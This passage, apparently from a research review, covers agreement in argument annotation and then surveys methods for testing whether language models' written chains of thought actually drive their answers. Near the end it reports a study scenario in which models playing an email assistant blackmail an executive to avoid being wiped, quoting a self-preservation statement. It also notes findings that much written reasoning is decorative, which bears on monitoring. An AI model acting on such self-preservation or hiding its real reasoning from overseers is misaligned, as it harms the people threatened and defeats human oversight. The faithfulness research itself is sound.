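The same annotations can produce very different agreement scores depending on the coefficient and how it is calculated. *Argument Mining Driven Analysis of Peer-Reviews* (2020) reports an alpha of 0.86 for one set of annotations when only the labels count, and 0.57 when the length of the overlap counts as well. Habernal and Gurevych got an α_U of 0.25 for claims when they calculated it for each document and took the average, but 0.54 when they first joined all the documents into one text.

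Kappa also depends on how common a label is. Suppose two annotators are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 82% of the steps whether half or a tenth of them are load-bearing, but kappa will be about 0.64 in the first case and 0.39 in the second. A corpus of short, dense arguments will therefore tend to give a higher kappa than a corpus of newspaper articles, even if the annotators are equally skilled.

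Another problem is that annotators in different studies often start from different points. The students who labelled the short German texts received them already divided into segments, while Habernal and Gurevych's annotators had to find the boundaries themselves. The study of school students' essays measured agreement on links only between parts that at least two annotators had already identified in nearly the same place, which excluded some of the harder cases.

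Agreement scores are safest to compare when the same people did both tasks on the same texts and agreement was measured with the same coefficient. These comparisons suggest that linking the parts of an argument is usually harder than finding them, though the claims annotated in Stab and Gurevych's study are an exception. They don't support a ranking of all the tasks in this section.

### Why annotators disagree

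Pastor and Oostdijk recorded how agreement changed as they developed their annotation instructions, which helps show where disagreement came from. Three master's students labelled four sets of tweets and met to discuss each set after labelling it. In the first set, alpha for whether a tweet left something unstated was 0.02, about what guessing would produce.

For the second set, the students had to write out each argument as premises and a conclusion, and agreement began to improve. For the third, the researchers defined more precisely which political content counted, and alpha reached 0.45. The students' reading skills had presumably not improved much in the meantime, so much of the early disagreement was about what the question meant.

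In the fourth set, alpha fell to 0.31. On review, one student's work contained runs of poor answers, especially near the end of a set, where the reconstructions were off-topic or ignored the instructions. Pastor and Oostdijk put this down to tiredness or overload and left the student out of the final study. Yet this student and another had a kappa of 0.75 in the same set, so a high score for one pair didn't help identify the unreliable annotator.

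Some disagreement remains even when the instructions are clear and the annotators are paying attention. The governor who puts parents' working hours first can understand the argument from sleep and still deny that it supports a nine o'clock start. An annotator with the same values might leave steps 2, 4 and 5 unmarked, and it would be wrong to record this as a mistake.

Researchers can often tell which kind of disagreement has occurred. If annotators see the same step again weeks later and reverse their answers but cannot say why, the first answers were probably slips. If annotators split into two groups with high agreement within each, the guidelines may allow two readings. If two annotators understand each other's reasons and still give different answers, they probably interpret the argument differently.

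Habernal and Gurevych describe a case that falls between the last two. A parent wrote that they sent their children to public schools for the links with the local community, and added that learning to contribute to society is the best value a child can inherit. One annotator marked this as two premises and another as one. The researchers call this decision subjective, but a stricter rule about when to split a passage might have settled it.

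Adjudication, in which annotators or an expert decide on a single final label, is appropriate when disagreements come from slips or unclear instructions. After changing the instructions, researchers should relabel the earlier texts. For real differences of interpretation, it is better to keep every label, because a single label would hide that the conclusion depends on different steps for different readers.

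Where adjudication is appropriate, discussion has an advantage over majority voting. Stab and Gurevych dropped majority voting because the labels in an argument depend on each other, so choosing a different claim changes which sentences are premises. Majority voting has the same problem with load-bearing steps. Suppose one annotator thinks the conclusion depends on steps 2, 4 and 5, another on step 6, and a third on step 7. No step gets two votes, so a majority vote would mark no step as load-bearing.

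Keeping annotators' disagreements in the data may also help when training models. In preliminary experiments, Pastor and Oostdijk found that models trained on the spread of labels detected unstated content better than models trained on the majority label. The improvement was largest for the tweets annotators disagreed about most.

### Asking what the conclusion depends on

These annotators all marked what a sentence does, what it is connected to or what is missing, but none were asked directly which steps the conclusion depends on.

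The closest thing to an omission test is a check that Habernal and Gurevych used for backing, their label for personal experience and other additional evidence. Removing the backing was supposed to leave an argument that was weaker but still made sense. Agreement on backing in comments and forum posts was 0.48, compared with 0.69 for premises. The check was only one part of the definition of backing, and nobody recorded its results separately, so the difference doesn't show that people are bad at omission tests.

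Legal judgments would be a good place to ask annotators which steps are load-bearing, because Wambaugh's test already provides a wording for the question and lawyers have a practical reason to care about the answer. But a label for the ratio decidendi would need to record whether the annotator was looking for a necessary proposition or one the judge gave as a reason. Otherwise, when a judgment has two sufficient reasons, annotators would disagree because they used different definitions rather than because they read the judgment differently.

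### Language models as annotators

Language models can label thousands of steps cheaply and without fatigue. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of their consistency on arguments. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rated 15 aspects of quality, such as whether an argument's premises are enough to draw its conclusion. The paper reports consistent ratings and moderately high agreement with human experts on most aspects.

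The comparison with people is less informative than it looks, because the researchers counted repeated runs of the same model as separate annotators. They ran each prompt at least three times, at a setting that kept the output fairly predictable. Agreement between those runs measures how stable one model is rather than how far different annotators agree.

The researchers also selected the human labels for agreement. They chose the three experts from a group of seven based on how well they agreed in a pilot study. Where more than three students had rated an argument, they kept the three sets of ratings that agreed best. They also found that adding models as annotators could raise overall agreement, but any annotator who gives consistent answers near the middle of the group can do that without making the labels more accurate.

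The wording of the prompt also changed the ratings. GPT-3.5 strongly favoured "medium" with the experts' definitions, but gave more "high" ratings with simplified ones. These models are now very old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but a comparison using a newer model would have the same problems.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In Calvo Figueras and Agerri's benchmark, models barely agreed with people about which critical questions were useful. The two models that judged moral arguments for Henselmans and colleagues did better, agreeing with each other 89.6% of the time. If each model failed about 18% of the defences, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.65, which would be respectable for human annotators.

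But agreement between models doesn't establish that they are right. Models learn from much of the same text, and some learn from the output of others, so they can easily make the same mistake. Suppose two models both treat any sentence containing digits as important evidence. In the school argument, they would mark steps 1, 2 and 3 as load-bearing and leave out steps 4 to 7, so their kappa would be 1. But the load-bearing steps on the support map are 2, 4, 5 and 6, so both models would be right about only two of the seven steps.

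Human annotators can also share a shortcut, like the students who always chose the first segment. But researchers can recruit people with different training and ask them to explain their labels, whereas a second model may add very little independent evidence. A model's explanation of its label also may not reflect how it chose that label.

Lee and colleagues had people check Gemini's error labels. This is a better example to follow, because comparing the labels with another model's could not by itself have shown which were wrong. Anyone using a model to find load-bearing steps should test it on texts that people have labelled independently. They should also report its accuracy separately for the rare label, because a model that marked nothing would still match the first annotator on 82 of 100 steps.

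### A design for annotating load-bearing steps

A study of load-bearing steps should separate dividing the text into steps from judging support. One person can divide each text using the rule for splitting sentences, and a second can independently divide a sample to measure agreement on boundaries. All the annotators then judge the same numbered steps. The list should include unstated warrants, marked as supplied, because annotators can't say that a conclusion depends on something they haven't been shown. Annotators should also be able to add a warrant that the list lacks.

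The instructions need to specify whose standards apply. For the school argument, annotators could judge from the standpoint of a governor who has no personal interest in the timetable and wants to be at least 70% sure before voting for a change. Without a shared standard, some annotators will ask whether any support remains and others whether the conclusion is still certain.

These questions would cover most of what the removal tests require:

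| Question | A reasonable answer for step 5 |
|---|---|
| Which step is the conclusion? | Step 8 |
| Did the writer offer this step as a reason, as background or as a reply to an objection? | A reason |
| If you had no idea whether this step was true, would the remaining support be as strong, weaker but enough, or not enough? | Not enough, unless the bus saving is large |
| If this step was false, which of those would it be? | Not enough, unless the bus saving is large |
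| Which other steps does it need in order to count as a reason? | Steps 2 and 4 |
| Is there another reason that would be enough without it? | Possibly step 6 |

The third and fourth questions are the omission and reversal tests. The last two keep every step from looking unimportant when an argument contains redundant reasons. Annotators should answer the questions for one step at a time, with the full argument in view.

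Training could follow Pastor and Oostdijk's approach, with rounds of about 40 short texts, each followed by a discussion. Once agreement stops improving, the researchers should stop changing the instructions and measure agreement on new texts before any further discussion. Annotators who often misidentify the conclusion need more training or a different task. Giving annotators some texts twice and adding an obviously irrelevant sentence to a few others also helps, because both reveal careless work without comparing annotators with each other.

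Three annotators per text are enough to calculate an agreement coefficient but too few to study differences of interpretation. Suppose a fifth of competent readers hold a minority view about a step. The chance that at least two annotators will express it is only about 10% with three annotators, 26% with five and 62% with ten. A reasonable compromise is to have five people label every text and ten label a smaller set. If values matter to the subject, the annotators should come from different backgrounds, because five teachers, for example, might all accept the warrant about learning without noticing it.

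Kappa estimates are also imprecise when few steps are annotated. In the example with 100 steps, the kappa of 0.48 has a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.72, which ranges from poor to fairly good agreement. Reducing the margin to 0.1 in each direction would take nearly 600 steps, and more in practice because steps from the same argument aren't independent.

Researchers should publish the full table of answers for each question as well as kappa or alpha, so readers can see how rare the label was and how often annotators agreed when one of them said yes. They should report agreement before and after discussion separately, and say who the annotators were and how they were chosen. They should also release every individual label. If three of five annotators think the conclusion depends on step 5, anyone who later compares the annotation with a model's behaviour needs to know about that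 split.

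## Deleting or altering the steps a model wrote

Suppose a language model wrote the school argument and answered nine. To find out whether step 5 affected that answer, researchers would usually change the written steps, give them back to the model with the question, and see whether it still answers nine.

The best-known early tests of this kind are in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Tamera Lanham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They cut the reasoning off partway and made the model answer, or put a mistake into one step and had the model continue from there. They also paraphrased the reasoning to check whether its exact wording carried hidden information, and replaced it with a row of dots to check whether the model only needed more time to compute. The paraphrases worked about as well as the originals, and the dots didn't help. Cutting the reasoning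 short or adding a mistake changed many answers on some tasks and few on others. On most tasks, larger models depended less on the reasoning they had written.

Those models are very old, but researchers still use most of these changes. They also delete single steps or train the model to unlearn a step's content.

| Procedure | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | Every step after a chosen point disappears | The question and the earlier steps |
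| Deleting | One step disappears | The question and the other steps |
| Corrupting | One step becomes false | The question and the earlier steps, and sometimes the later ones |
| Paraphrasing | The wording | The meaning |
| Unlearning | The model itself | The question; the model answers without any written steps |

Whenever the model is given written steps, step 8 must be deleted too, because otherwise the model can copy "nine" from it even if the other steps were deleted or changed. Paraphrasing now serves mostly as a control. If rewording step 5 changes the answer as often as making it false does, the model is probably responding to the wording rather than the reason.

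### Cutting the reasoning short

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains of thought after every sentence and made the model answer each time. They recorded *p*(*i*), the probability of the model's favourite answer after *i* sentences, and calculated how much each sentence added:

Δ(*i*) = *p*(*i*) − *p*(*i* − 1).

They call the sentence with the largest Δ the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to mathematics problems, this rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models often kept hedging and rechecking after it, but their answers hardly changed.

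The researchers then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. When they altered a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for the same change after it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model still had the intact early steps when the later ones were altered. The later steps can also have some influence, since altering half their numbers changed 28% of answers.

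A step that checks for mistakes and finds none also leaves the answer unchanged, so cutting the reasoning short can't show that the check might have caught a mistake.

The procedure is easy to use on prose because it requires no rewriting. But when several steps work only together, it gives too much credit to the last one. If steps 2, 4 and 5 raise the model's confidence in nine only when all three are present, that confidence will jump at step 5 because that step comes last. Scalena and colleagues also kept only problems that the model got wrong without reasoning, so their results don't cover questions it could already answer.

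### Deleting one step

AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, deletes each sentence in turn and leaves the rest of the text alone. The model writes nothing new. It only calculates how probable each later sentence is with and without the deleted one:

importance of *i* for *j* = log P(*j* given all earlier text) − log P(*j* given all earlier text except *i*).

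Each log probability is an average per token. The method also deletes sentences from the question to compare the question's influence with that of the steps. In tests on four models, the question mattered most at the start, less as the reasoning developed, and more again somewhere past the middle.

To check the rankings, the researchers deleted the top-ranked sentences and measured how far the probability of later text fell. AttriCoT beat the masking method from Thought Anchors in 19 of 20 comparisons, although the check favours AttriCoT because it repeats the operation that produced AttriCoT's rankings. On one model's solutions to school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 231 and the model's own rankings scored at most 107, which suggests that asking a model which of its steps mattered is a poor substitute for testing them.

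AttriCoT doesn't need numbers in the text, so it can also be applied to prose. Its main weakness there is overdetermination: when two reasons are each enough to support the answer, deleting one may have little effect because the other remains. A version that also deletes random pairs of sentences scored only slightly better. Its formula adds up separate effects, so it can't represent two reasons that are each enough.

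### Corrupting a step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, change each number in a step by one, two or three, and make the model answer immediately after that step. They measure how far its confidence in its original answer moves, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The True Thinking Score (TTS) is the average size of the two movements:

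TTS = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

Corrupting a step while the earlier steps are intact tests whether the step is necessary, and corrupting it after they have been altered tests whether it can lead to the answer without much help from them. Suppose corrupting step 5 lowers a model's confidence in the answer "nine" from 0.80 to 0.60 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.46 when they are altered. The score is the average of the two drops, 0.20 and 0.04, which is 0.12.

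Most steps score much lower than that. In a small model's solutions to competition problems, the average was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. On a mathematics benchmark, over 30% of the steps from Kimi-K2.6, a far larger model from 2026, scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative. When they deleted the lower-scoring half of another model's steps, the model kept most of its accuracy, but deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This is good evidence that high-scoring steps matter.

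A low score is harder to interpret. An early step may set up the whole solution, but if the model can't answer yet with either the original or the altered step, its confidence barely changes. Step 2 of the school argument could score close to zero for this reason.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt one step and delete everything after it. They then measure the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one, using the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities. Their measure, normalized logit difference decay (NLDD), is the percentage of the margin that disappears:

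NLDD = 100 × (original margin − margin after corruption) / |original margin|.

This formula gives 75 when the margin falls from 4 to 1 and a negative number when the margin rises. The researchers also divide both margins by a constant meant to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out of the formula.

On arithmetic problems, the average score was about 97 for Llama 3.1, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder and 61 for Gemma 2. On logic puzzles with invented words, it was 21 for Llama, 84 for DeepSeek-Coder and −52 for Gemma. Gemma got 99% of these puzzles right and became more confident after the corruption, so Ye and colleagues conclude that its reasoning was a rationalization. But they acknowledge that deleting the later steps makes the result ambiguous. A low score may mean that the model didn't rely on the corrupted step, or that the earlier steps were already enough to reach the answer. Gemma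 might also do better with less text. Cutting the reasoning at the same place without corrupting anything would help separate these explanations.

In their logic puzzles, they corrupt a step that contains no numbers by changing "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". This is Wambaugh's reversal test applied to a model.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimate the probability that a step is both necessary and sufficient (PNS). (This Yu is not the philosopher who counts argument schemes.) They start with a chain of thought that reaches the correct answer, replace one step with an alternative, and have a model write the rest again *k* times, a form of resampling. Another model then scores each new chain:

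PNS ≈ 1 − average score of the *k* new chains.

If seven of ten new chains succeed, the step gets a score of 0.3. The algorithm prunes steps that score below a chosen threshold. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, pruning cut DeepSeek-R1's chains from 368 words to 168 on average and raised their accuracy from 87.1% to 94.9%. But the algorithm uses the correct answer while pruning, which may explain the higher accuracy. In a fairer test, DeepSeek-V3 saw pruned chains as examples before it answered new questions. It scored 83.6%, compared with 83.8% when it saw ordinary chains, and wrote about a quarter as many words.

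PNS works on prose, as these everyday questions show. Its drawback as a check of faithfulness is that the scoring model judges whether a new chain is coherent and logical as well as whether it succeeds, so the result mixes a step's support role with its causal role.

### Unlearning a step

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, object that deleting a sentence from the text doesn't delete it from the model. A model that already knows that tired teenagers learn less can supply step 4 itself, as many human readers would. So they train the model until the step's main words become less probable, adjusting only a part of the network that seems to store facts. The model then answers the question without writing any reasoning. The effect of step *i* is

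P(original answer before unlearning) − P(original answer after unlearning step *i*).

They count a chain of thought as faithful if unlearning even one of its steps changes the answer. Across four small models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, this happened for 22% to 71% of questions. In 12 of 16 comparisons, unlearning changed more answers than Lanham's method of adding a mistake.

The researchers also checked for side effects. The models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, and roughly 95% or more of their answers to other questions stayed the same. These are good controls, but small side effects add up over several steps. If unlearning each step has a 3% chance of changing the answer through a side effect, about 14% of five-step chains will count as faithful by accident.

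In a small study, people rated how well individual steps supported the model's answer. Their ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effects of unlearning. Noisy ratings could explain part of this weak correlation, but it suggests that how well a step supports the answer is a poor guide to how much these models relied on its content.

Unlearning shows whether a step expresses something the model knows and uses. It doesn't directly measure the written step's causal role, because the model answers with no written steps present. The method suits step 4, a general fact that a model could have learned in training. It suits step 2 much less if the user supplied the survey, because the 6.4 hours is then in the question and there is nothing to unlearn. Moral principles would probably also be difficult to unlearn, since a model's knowledge that promises matter is unlikely to be separable from much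 else it knows.

### Changing a reason that contains no numbers

Small numerical changes are a poor test even of step 2. The six changes that Zhao and colleagues allow would turn 6.4 hours into 3.4, 4.4, 5.4, 7.4, 8.4 or 9.4. The three lower figures strengthen the case for a later start, 7.4 weakens it slightly, and only 8.4 and 9.4 defeat it.

The TTS method deletes a step that has no numbers instead of altering it, and leaves earlier steps without numbers unchanged. In an argument with no numbers, both halves of the TTS formula therefore measure the same thing, and the score becomes an ordinary deletion test.

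For CommonsenseQA, GPT-5 rewrote the model's reasons. One question is where to find magazines alongside other printed works, and the model's reason for its answer is that bookstores "are designed to sell both books and periodicals". GPT-5 changed "bookstores" to "train stations". This makes the reason false, but a train station is also one of the other options, so a model that switches to it may only be responding to the name, not to the false reason. Writing that bookstores sell books but not periodicals would be a cleaner change.

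A comparable change to a moral or medical reason should take away the force of that reason and do nothing else:

| Original step | Better change | Worse change |
|---|---|---|
| When nearby schools moved their start to nine, pupils slept longer. | When nearby schools moved their start to nine, pupils slept no longer. | When nearby schools moved their start to nine, pupils missed sports practice. |
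| The pain comes on with exercise, which suggests a heart problem. | The pain comes on with exercise, which tells us little about its cause. | The pain comes on after meals, which suggests a stomach problem. |
| You promised your sister you would come, which is a strong reason to go. | You promised your sister you would come, but so casually that it is hardly a reason to go. | Your sister has treated you badly for years. |

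The worse changes add a new reason or point to a different answer. The better changes to the medical and moral steps also keep the facts and alter only the inferences drawn from them. The facts usually come from the question, so a step that changes them can contradict it, and the model may notice and ignore the step. Changing the question to match would test how the model responds to a different patient, not whether the written step mattered.

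People who don't know which version is the original can check the change by listing what each version claims. The lists should differ only on the intended point. They can also judge whether one version sounds less confident or less sympathetic than the other, and how much each supports the conclusion. Ye and colleagues filter out corrupted steps that differ from the original in length by more than two tokens or that the model rates as much less probable. These filters catch clumsy rewrites, but they don't detect whether a rewrite has added a reason.

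The experiment also needs a paraphrase of the same step and a harmless change elsewhere, such as replacing 1974 with 1975. Suppose these controls change the answer 8% of the time and corrupting step 5 changes it 30% of the time. Only the difference of 22 percentage points is evidence that the model used the reason. Any single rewrite may have an unnoticed side effect, so it is best to try several for each reason. Later steps that repeat the original reason must also change, or the text will contradict itself.

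### Sixteen models and six tasks

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran deletion tests on 16 models, including several that only their developers can inspect. The six tasks were judging whether reviews were positive, sorting news by topic, and answering questions on school mathematics, school science, everyday knowledge and medical exams. Only four models did all six tasks. Most tests used several hundred questions.

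They deleted each sentence of a response in turn, showed the model the question and the remaining sentences, and recorded its new answer. Necessity is the share of deletions that changed the answer. They also showed each sentence alone with the question, and sufficiency is the share of sentences that brought back the original answer. Their overall score is

necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

Here are the results on the medical questions for four of the models:

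| Model | Correct answers | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.4% | 1.7% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.0% | 4.0% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.6% | 64.6% | 22.1% |
| Nemotron Ultra | 26.2% | 73.2% | 24.1% |

Claude answered 486 questions, writing about six steps per answer. Only 1.7% of deletions changed the answer, but because each answer had several steps, as many as one question in ten could have had a step whose deletion changed the answer.

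Claude's necessity was low on every task, at most 14.8%, on reviews. GPT-5.4 had 0.1% on reviews and 8.8% on mathematics. But o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, had about 88% on both, and two DeepSeek-R1 models had over 90% on mathematics. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models' steps are decorative, and that models use their steps if developers train them to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Their argument about training is partly circular, because they classify Grok 4's reasoning mode as lacking such training based on how it behaved in their tests. They note that its developer hasn't said how it was trained.

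The high figures also look unreliable. When o4-mini received a review and one sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time, though guessing between the two possible answers would have matched about half the time. Most likely, many responses were blank or unreadable and the software counted them as changed answers, which would raise necessity and lower sufficiency.

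The same problem may affect Gemini and Nemotron, which had high necessity and very low accuracy on the medical questions. Basu and Chakraborty attribute Gemini's low score to real mistakes. But they also report that their own software at first misread Claude's answers about news topics, giving 27% accuracy and 73% necessity. After they fixed the error, the figures were 86% and 3.5%.

Claude's low necessity on the medical questions is more trustworthy, because unreadable answers would have raised it.

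### Whether unnecessary steps are decorative

In one of the paper's examples, a 61-year-old man has kidney injury two weeks after a heart procedure. A model's response goes through the findings, including a raised count of one kind of white blood cell, and diagnoses cholesterol crystals blocking small blood vessels. If deleting the sentence about white blood cells leaves the diagnosis unchanged, the diagnosis might not have depended on that sentence, but there are several other possible explanations.

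Necessity may be very low because the steps back each other up. If a model has two separate routes to its answer and each is enough on its own, deleting any single step changes nothing, so necessity is zero. Basu and Chakraborty are therefore wrong to argue that such redundancy can't explain very low necessity. They reason that if a model has *k* independent routes, deleting a step disrupts at most 1/*k* of them, so a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes.

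Another of their experiments suggests that Claude sometimes uses its steps. They wrote 100 short reviews with one clear sign of the reviewer's opinion and 100 with conflicting signs. Deleting a step changed Claude's answer 3% of the time for the clear reviews and 35% for the conflicting ones. Answers to the conflicting reviews may also be more likely to change after any edit, so the experiment needs a control that paraphrases steps instead of deleting them.

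The question alone may be enough for Claude to reach its answer. It stayed in the prompt throughout, and the white blood cell count comes from its description of the patient, so Claude still had that finding after the sentence was deleted. This could also explain the high sufficiency, since the question was in the prompt for that test too. Claude's answers with no steps at all would be a useful comparison, but the paper doesn't give them for the medical questions.

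If the question alone is enough for the model to reach its answer, the model didn't need the written steps, but they could still describe its reasoning accurately. The model may go through similar considerations internally whether or not it writes them down, and a deletion test can't rule this out.

The remaining sentences may also reveal the answer. In the example, the last step names the diagnosis, and the published procedure leaves that step in because it removes only fragments under 15 characters. A model that can still read the diagnosis has little need for the white blood cell count.

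Finally, the visible text may not be all of the model's reasoning. Some of the 16 models reason in hidden text before they respond, and may do so again each time they see the shortened version. The deleted sentence could then be part of a summary, and the model could work out the missing step again in its hidden reasoning.

Several tests on the same response would help to tell these explanations apart:

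| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The answer stays the same with no steps | The question was enough |
| The answer changes with no steps, but not when any one step is missing | The steps back each other up |
| The answer changes when a step is false, but not when it is missing | The model follows the step but can supply it itself |
| The answer stays the same even when every step is false | The model ignores the written steps |

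The tests should leave out any sentence that states the answer, and they work best on models without hidden reasoning. Until someone runs them, the 1.7% figure is good evidence that deleting one visible sentence rarely changes Claude's medical answers, but weak evidence that those sentences had no effect on the answers.

### Where written reasoning adds little accuracy

Deleting a step should matter less on questions that a model can answer equally well without writing out steps. Zayne Sprague and colleagues found many such questions in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024), for which they combined results from more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Written reasoning helped a lot with mathematics and formal logic but only a little elsewhere. On a broad test of knowledge, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

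Few of those models had the training in long reasoning that is now standard, so the result may not hold today. The newer evidence is mixed, but Basu and Chakraborty's results fit the older pattern. In their tests, written reasoning lowered accuracy on reviews by one percentage point for DeepSeek-V3.2 and five for Claude, and the necessity of single steps was 11% and 15%, respectively.

They also report that reasoning raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on school mathematics by 94 points, although only 1% of deletions changed its answer. If that is right, a chain of thought can be vital as a whole even when hardly any single step is. But when Kimi answered without reasoning, it scored only 3% on reviews, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so its direct answers were probably unreadable rather than wrong. The researchers tried three prompts to rule this out, and Kimi scored 0% with all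 of them, which makes a technical fault look more likely.

Even a reliable measure of accuracy can miss the effect of reasoning. If written reasoning corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, accuracy stays the same. Many moral questions also have no agreed answer, so accuracy can't be measured. Small gains in accuracy on other informal tasks therefore don't show that moral reasons have no effect, and researchers will have to test moral arguments directly, as Du and colleagues did.

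## Sampling a model's reasoning again from a chosen step

When researchers delete or rewrite a step, they give the model text that it might never have written. The answer may then change only because the text is unusual, or stay the same because the model detected the edit and corrected for it.

Models often repair reasoning that has been edited. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the reasoning of nine models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve, then had each model continue eight times. The models usually still reached the right answer, even though the edits included false facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia. After a passage about slavery was inserted into its reasoning about a two-digit number, one model wrote that the passage was unrelated to the problem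 and continued. About 15% of sentences in ordinary reasoning expressed doubt, and this share jumped after most kinds of edit before returning to normal within about five sentences.

By contrast, when another model paraphrased all the reasoning up to a chosen point, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 8%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other edit. The paraphrasing probably removed hesitations that lead a model to check its work. Paraphrasing a single step should do less harm, but a paraphrase used as a control should still keep words like "wait" and "perhaps".

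The rest of the text can also preserve what an edit removed. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave two small models a task in which they could move unlocked files but not locked ones. Changing only the sentences that said whether a file was locked altered the model's action in just one case, presumably because the edited reasoning still contained the plan to leave the file alone. When the researchers replaced all of the reasoning with reasoning written for an unlocked file, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, compared with none when it used its own reasoning.

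To resample, the researcher cuts the chain of thought just before a step and has the model generate the rest again. This avoids inserting text the model didn't write. Generation is partly random, so one new continuation shows little, and the researcher needs many.

### How Thought Anchors measures a step

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this procedure for each sentence:

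1. Keep the text up to and including the sentence, have the model finish it 100 times, and record the answers.
2. Cut the text just before the sentence and have the model finish it 100 times. The first new sentence in each continuation is the replacement.
3. Set aside the continuations whose replacement means much the same as the original.
4. Compare the answers from the remaining continuations with those from step 1 of the procedure.

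They compare the answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*a*) log [*P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*)].

Here *Q*(*a*) is the share of continuations that give answer *a* when the sentence stays, and *P*(*a*) is the share after resampling. The result is the sentence's resampling importance if *P* includes every resampled continuation, and its counterfactual importance if *P* includes only those with a different meaning.

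Suppose a model answers nine in 80% of continuations that keep step 5 of the school argument. It then writes 100 new continuations from just before step 5. In 60 of them it repeats the claim that pupils at nearby schools slept longer, and it answers nine in 80% of those. In the other 40 it writes something else, and it answers nine in half of those. Overall it answers nine 68% of the time, so the resampling importance is only about 0.04. The counterfactual importance is about 0.22 because it leaves out the 60 continuations that repeat step 5.

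Bogdan and colleagues applied this to DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten hard mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. They used one correct and one incorrect chain for each problem, averaging 144 sentences each. Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that reversed an earlier step, had the highest counterfactual importance. Calculations scored lower, although they made up about a third of all sentences. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed a similar pattern on the same problems.

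Stopping the reasoning early and forcing an answer gave a different ranking, with calculations at the top. A calculation often reveals the answer, but an earlier plan may already have made that calculation almost inevitable.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It multiplied five digits by four and was heading for 20, which is one too many because the first binary digit would be a zero. In sentence 13, it suggested converting the number to decimal instead, and the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. This sentence gives no reason to believe that the answer is 19, so it has little or no support role, but its causal role is large. In their summary of the work, Bogdan and Macar warn that people who pick out important sentences by eye will often miss ones like this.

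The procedure also measures links between sentences by comparing how often a later sentence appears with and without an earlier one. In a problem about page numbers, the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made the model 32 percentage points more likely to go through its steps again. This figure includes indirect effects through the sentences in between. The paper's separate attention-masking method, which Lee and colleagues compared with ReasoningFlow, is meant to exclude them.

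Twenty chains about mathematics are limited evidence about informal argument. Resampling also doesn't solve the problem of spare reasons. If the model replaces step 5 with the bus saving and still answers nine, step 5 gets a low score. That score correctly reflects that the model would have reached nine anyway, but the answer in the original text may still have come from the sleep argument. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* makes a similar distinction. Resampling measures effects across the range of chains a model might write, while the paper's deletion method measures effects within one particular chain and needs much less computation.

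### Statements that keep coming back

When a step is removed from a model's reasoning, the model may write it again several sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) designed a measure for this and tested it mainly on decisions that involve no calculation. In their main scenario, the model plays Alex, a company's AI assistant with access to its email. Alex learns that Kyle, an executive, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at five o'clock. Sometimes the model writes to Kyle and threatens to reveal the affair.

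The researchers collected 20 chains ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled every sentence 100 times. To measure a sentence's resilience, they cut the text just before it, let the model continue, and looked for the most similar sentence in the new text. If that sentence was similar enough to the original, they cut the text there and resampled again. Resilience is the number of rounds in which the content comes back. If step 5 came back in each of the first two rounds but not in the third, its resilience would be 2.

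They then defined "counterfactual++ importance", which compares the answers when the sentence stays with the answers when nothing similar appears anywhere in the rest of the text:

D(answers with the content absent throughout ‖ answers with the sentence kept).

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind of sentence. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of sentences that planned the blackmail. The simpler counterfactual importance had shown little difference between kinds of sentence, so the difference became clear only when the content was removed completely. Inserting extra statements about self-preservation also had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail.

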